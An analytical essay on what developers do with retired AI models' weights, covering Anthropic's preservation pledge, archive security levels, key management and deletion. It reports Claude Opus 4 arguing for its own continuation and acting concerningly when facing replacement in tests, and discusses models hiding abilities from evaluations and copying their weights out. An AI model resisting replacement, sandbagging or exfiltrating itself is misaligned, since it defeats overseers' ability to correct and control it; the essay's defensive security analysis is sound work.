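The strongest reason to publish a retired model is that some people need that particular model. After a developer withdraws a closed model, neither the scientists who reported experiments on it nor critics who doubt the results can repeat those experiments. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally or how further training changed its behaviour. Users who built a product or routine around a model lose access to it when the company switches it off, even if its replacement scores higher on benchmarks.

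Supporters of open models also make arguments that apply to both new and old models. Alomar reports the view that openness promotes transparency and helps smaller companies and universities compete. OpenAI mentions health care in poorer countries, where people may need a model that is cheap and keeps patients' data on local machines. gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations.

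For a retired model these general benefits are small, because people who want a free model usually want a recent one. In July 2025, five of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary*. xAI's page for Grok 2 shows 7,813 downloads in a month, seven retrained versions and no hosting company offering the model. Low use also keeps misuse low, but it leaves research and users' attachment to a particular model as the main reasons to publish old models.

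OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the weights of a retired flagship model, though none of them appears to have said publicly that it never will. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are separate models built for release. Open-weight models surpassed GPT-4 in 2024, and OpenAI has still not published GPT-4's weights, which shows that low strategic value is not enough to make a company publish.

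Companies have practical reasons to build a new open model rather than release the weights of an old one. They can filter the new model's training data, choose a size that people can run and leave out anything they consider a trade secret. With a retired flagship, those choices are already fixed.

The test OpenAI used for gpt-oss would still work on GPT-4. Its staff would remove the refusals, retrain the model on biology and hacking, and compare it with open models. gpt-oss-120b leads GPT-4 by 15 points on Epoch's index, which suggests that GPT-4 would do badly in that comparison. Waiting also improves the test, because a tester in 2026 can use attack methods that did not exist when GPT-4 was new and knows which open models exist. xAI could have run a similar test on Grok 2, which it published after twelve months, but it has released no sign that it did.

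## Anthropic's archive: guarding models that are kept but no longer served

A developer can keep a retired model's weights private instead of publishing or destroying them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. Its archive will therefore grow with each release, and the company has set no date when it can stop guarding any of the models.

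### The promise and the reasons for it

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, covers all publicly released models and all models in significant internal use from then on. The company called it a small and low-cost first step.

Anthropic named four downsides to retiring old models. In its tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Some users find a particular model especially useful or compelling even after a better one comes out. Researchers lose the chance to compare past models with current ones. Most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

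The tests included fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 was about to be taken offline. It argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means of persuasion, but when a scenario left it no ethical option, it behaved in ways Anthropic calls concerning.

Stored weights help users only if Anthropic runs the model again. The company says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, divides this cost into keeping each old model compatible with changing systems and keeping machines ready for requests that may rarely come. Storing the weights involves neither cost, so Anthropic can promise to store every model but not to keep every model available.

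Anthropic has not explained how it protects the stored copies. Its promise to maintain at least ASL-3 protections presumably covers Claude Opus 4 in storage as well as in use, but not the company's earlier models.

Mowshowitz wrote at the time that Anthropic had gone further than any other AI company he knew of, though he assumed it had already been keeping its old weights. Other developers may also keep old weights without promising to. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after a public outcry, as the mathematician Haggstrom recounts in *On model weight preservation*. OpenAI could restore the model only because it still had the weights.

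### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still choose the model, and software developers can apply for access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this continued access because many users and researchers were fond of its character. When staff interviewed the model about its retirement, it asked for somewhere to publish its thoughts. They gave it a newsletter and review each post before publishing it. Anthropic has not committed to do any of this for other models.

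This kind of retirement changes little for security. A copy of Opus 3 must stay on machines that answer requests from the internet, where hackers can look for a way in. If Anthropic also keeps an archived copy, it has to defend both, because a thief could steal the weights from either.

Keeping Opus 3 available to the public is probably acceptable, because it never needed ASL-3 protection and open-weight models have caught up with GPT-4 since its release. If Anthropic did the same for Opus 4, it would keep a model that might help novices make biological weapons on connected servers indefinitely. A company that wants both continued access and safe storage could keep public access only for models whose dangerous abilities people can already get elsewhere.

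### What builds up in an archive

Even a small yearly risk becomes large if an archive lasts long enough. If thieves have a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one theft over 30 years is 26%. If good security cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, the 30-year chance falls to 3%. A single break-in could also give thieves every model the company has ever made, unless it keeps them in separate places under separate keys.

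Most of those models would be of little use to a thief who can download better ones. The exceptions are models with an unusual dangerous ability and models that never had a public substitute, such as one the company used only for its own research. Anthropic's promise explicitly includes models used only internally, if that use was significant.

An archive may also hold versions without safety training. Anthropic did not specify in its promise whether it will keep these. Researchers would lose little if they were deleted, because staff can remove a model's refusals by training it a little further, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed. A skilled thief could do the same to the ordinary version, so deletion mainly protects against people who lack the skill or equipment for that training, whether they steal the weights themselves or get a copy after a theft.

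Versions saved partway through training are harder to replace, since recreating one means repeating much of the training run. Researchers can use a series of them to study when an ability first appeared. A rival could use the same series to work out how the developer trained the model, which is much harder to tell from the finished weights. A company that keeps such a series should therefore guard it for as long as its training methods are worth stealing, even after publishing the final model.

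### Why storage is easier to guard than a service

Much of the difficulty in securing weights comes from using them. A model that serves customers has to be online, and researchers who study or retrain it need access to the weights. An archived model needs neither, so a company can encrypt the file, copy it to a few disks, disconnect them and lock them away.

The table lists measures for stored weights that RAND adds at each security level.

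| Level | Measures for stored weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption with a key of at least 128 bits, a log of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Keys of at least 256 bits in a dedicated key system, a way to prevent or find stray copies |
| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines, no more than 20 people able to make copies, several approvals for each copy, including a senior executive's |
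| SL4 | Physically separate machines, a hardware cap on output of perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year, guards who prevent one or two people from entering without further approval |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network that lets out at most 50 gigabytes a month, keys with no alternative means of recovery |

The last row assumes that the company has chosen to isolate the network. RAND's alternative is to keep the weights inside sealed, tamper-proof hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the file. This would suit a model in service, but it needs equipment that did not exist in 2024 and that an archive doesn't need.

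RAND identified defending an internet-connected system as the main obstacle to SL5. An offline archive avoids that obstacle, so a developer could probably bring its old models close to SL5 before its current ones.

The limits on output need adjusting for an archive. RAND assumed models of a terabyte or more, but at 50 gigabytes a month a thief could copy a 500-gigabyte model, about the size of Grok 2's files, in ten months. Copying each weight at lower precision would reduce the amount of data to steal, and RAND recommends allowing for this. A cap that suits the newest model may therefore be too loose for a smaller, older one stored beside it. The simplest solution is a cap close to zero, since nobody needs regular output from models that aren't running.

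*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It is a first draft, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and focuses mainly on the case of a company close to automating its own AI research.

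The draft places the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and cut off from outside networks. A company may not connect two enclaves directly, so if data is too large for the outgoing limit, the company has to carry it from one enclave to the other on encrypted disks. At least two authorised people must always be present in the secure area. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the company's highest internal clearance.

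These rules would work well for an archive, though Thiergart and colleagues wrote them for models in use and do not mention archives, recovering lost keys or quantum-resistant encryption. The rules let each company set the capability thresholds above which a model goes in an enclave. A company could therefore move an old model out by deciding that it is no longer sensitive, and the draft gives no test for that decision.

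Disconnecting an archive from networks does not stop every attack. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET of 15 years of state efforts to break into disconnected systems, and someone could still bribe or threaten an archive's guards and custodians. Unlike in a busy service, a missing disk may also go unnoticed for months. Regular inspections help, and staff can check an encrypted file for damage or tampering without decrypting it by comparing its digital fingerprint with one they recorded earlier.

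### Stealing the file now and the key later

A thief who takes an encrypted copy of a model's weights without the key can keep the file for decades in the hope of getting the key or breaking the encryption. The company can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but the old key still opens the stolen one.

The encryption itself is unlikely to fail if the key is long enough. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, and the best known general method for a quantum computer would find the right one in about 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take more than ten trillion years. The same method would find a 128-bit key, RAND's minimum at SL1, in about 2^64 steps, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. No present quantum computer comes near that speed, but many working together would shorten the time. An archive meant to last for decades should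 use a 256-bit key.

How a company handles its keys is a more likely weakness. Many systems encrypt a file's key with a public-key method before sending it to another machine. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods most widely used today, so someone who had recorded the encrypted key and stolen the file could then decrypt both. A company can use public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers, and it can also keep the key in offline hardware and never send it over a network.

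A 256-bit key is also only 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper or memorise with some effort. Limits on outbound data that make a terabyte file hard to steal do not protect the key. A company should therefore keep keys and files in different places under different people, and treat the theft of an encrypted file as serious even if the key is safe.

But encryption also lets the company make stolen copies of the weights useless, along with its own, by destroying every copy of the key. This works only if the thief never got the key and the company hasn't lost track of any copies of it.

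### Not losing the key

A company that promises to preserve its models must also keep its own access to them. RAND's study covers the secrecy of weights and leaves out their availability. Its "irrecoverable key policy" for SL5 rules out any backup way to recover a lost key. This closes a route that thieves could use, but losing one key could then make the archive permanently unreadable.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest "split-knowledge" methods for approving operations on weights, in which no one person holds the whole secret. The standard example is a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose a company wants any three of five people to be able to recover a key. It picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each person one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can work out where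 it crosses the axis. Two people learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points. Real systems use arithmetic on a limited set of whole numbers, which makes the secrecy exact.

The table compares four ways of holding a key, using risks chosen for illustration. Over the archive's life, each custodian has a 10% chance of losing what they hold and a 10% chance of having it stolen, independently of the other custodians.

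| Arrangement | Chance that the company loses the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| Five people each have the whole key | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five people have pieces, and all five are needed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five people have pieces, and any three are enough | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring three of five key pieces reduces both risks more than tenfold compared with a single keyholder. The company can reduce them further by issuing new pieces every year and destroying the old ones, because a thief then has to collect three from the same year.

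The calculation is too optimistic if the custodians' risks are not independent. Five employees in one office could lose their pieces in the same fire, and a state that can recruit one of them may be able to recruit three. Custodians in different cities or organisations would be safer. An outsider could hold one piece of the key without breaking RAND's SL4 rules, which forbid giving outsiders access to the weights, because a single piece gives no access.

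To run Opus 3 in 2050, Anthropic would need the model's architecture, the software that runs it and chips that can run that software, as well as the weights and the key to decrypt them. Keeping the software costs little, but somebody has to adapt it as computers change, or the company will be unable to run the model even if it can decrypt the weights.

### If the company fails or someone buys it

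Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for at least as long as the company exists, but a stolen copy lasts indefinitely. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company fails, until they are safe to publish.

A failing company would be a bad custodian. It might lay off security staff while it still held the weights, and unpaid employees have a grievance and a motive to steal. Its creditors would want to sell anything valuable, including the models. The US government does not enforce its 2025 control on exporting weights, so that rule would not prevent a sale abroad, though the government has other powers over foreign purchases of American companies.

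Even without an emergency, a sale could weaken the promises. If a buyer absorbed and dissolved Anthropic, the lifetime of "Anthropic as a company" would arguably be over, and the buyer might not adopt Anthropic's security policy.

Anthropic could prepare for its own failure by giving pieces of the archive's keys to outside custodians, such as a university, a government laboratory or another developer. If it failed, they could pass the archive to a successor that met agreed security standards, or destroy their pieces if they found none. Anthropic would have to arrange this while it was financially healthy, because a bankrupt company may not be free to give its assets away. It would also have to decide which models a successor should keep, since nobody may want to pay to guard all of them.

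### Preserve or delete

Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have promised unconditionally to keep its models' weights. He thinks the company could plausibly discover after release that a model is extremely dangerous because of its abilities in biology, hacking or self-improvement. Tests before release miss some abilities, and a capable model might deliberately hide others. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because a thief might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out.

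Offline storage protects weights better against AI models than against human thieves. A model that nobody runs cannot act, and another model could reach its weights only through people or connected machines. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, and find that defences against state attackers also cover much of this threat. A human thief with enough money and time remains a danger as long as a copy exists.

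Anthropic's hope that preservation will make its models behave better is harder to assess. Haggstrom thinks that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should never have built it. Mowshowitz replies, in effect, that future models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones and act accordingly, so companies should form good habits early. Anthropic's announcement cites no test comparing models that expect preservation with models that expect deletion. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, and without it the hope of better behavior supports the policy only weakly.

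The argument from model welfare divides people even more. Simon Willison, quoted by Mowshowitz, dismisses the idea that current models have morally relevant preferences about retirement, while Haggstrom thinks the uncertainty justifies some precaution. The models' own statements do little to settle the question. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but outsiders reported much stronger reactions from the same model, and Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias the answers. If models have interests, storing their weights would make it possible to act on those interests later. Publishing the weights might harm the models, since anyone could then alter or run them however they liked.

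Research is the least disputed reason for keeping old weights. Willison says he is "100% in favor of archiving model weights", and Haggstrom accepts the need to compare old models with new ones. Deleting the weights makes this research impossible, including research on questions nobody has thought of yet.

These arguments easily favour keeping a model that open-weight models have overtaken in every dangerous field, because its theft would add almost no harm and storage costs little. They are much weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that nobody can get elsewhere. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposes keeping such a model in an isolated facility where safety researchers can study it, with a fixed date for permanent deletion. At a 0.1% yearly chance of theft, a five-year study would carry about a 0.5% risk, and probably more, since researchers have to decrypt and run the model. That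 risk might be acceptable for a model that is very good at hacking, because software makers could use the five years to fix the flaws it finds. It would be much harder to justify for a model that could help start a pandemic.

Anthropic's promise has no exception for either case. The company could add a narrow one now, naming the abilities that would lead it to destroy a model's keys, rather than break the promise in an emergency. The exception might make the promise less reassuring to models that read it, but only to those that are most dangerous to keep.
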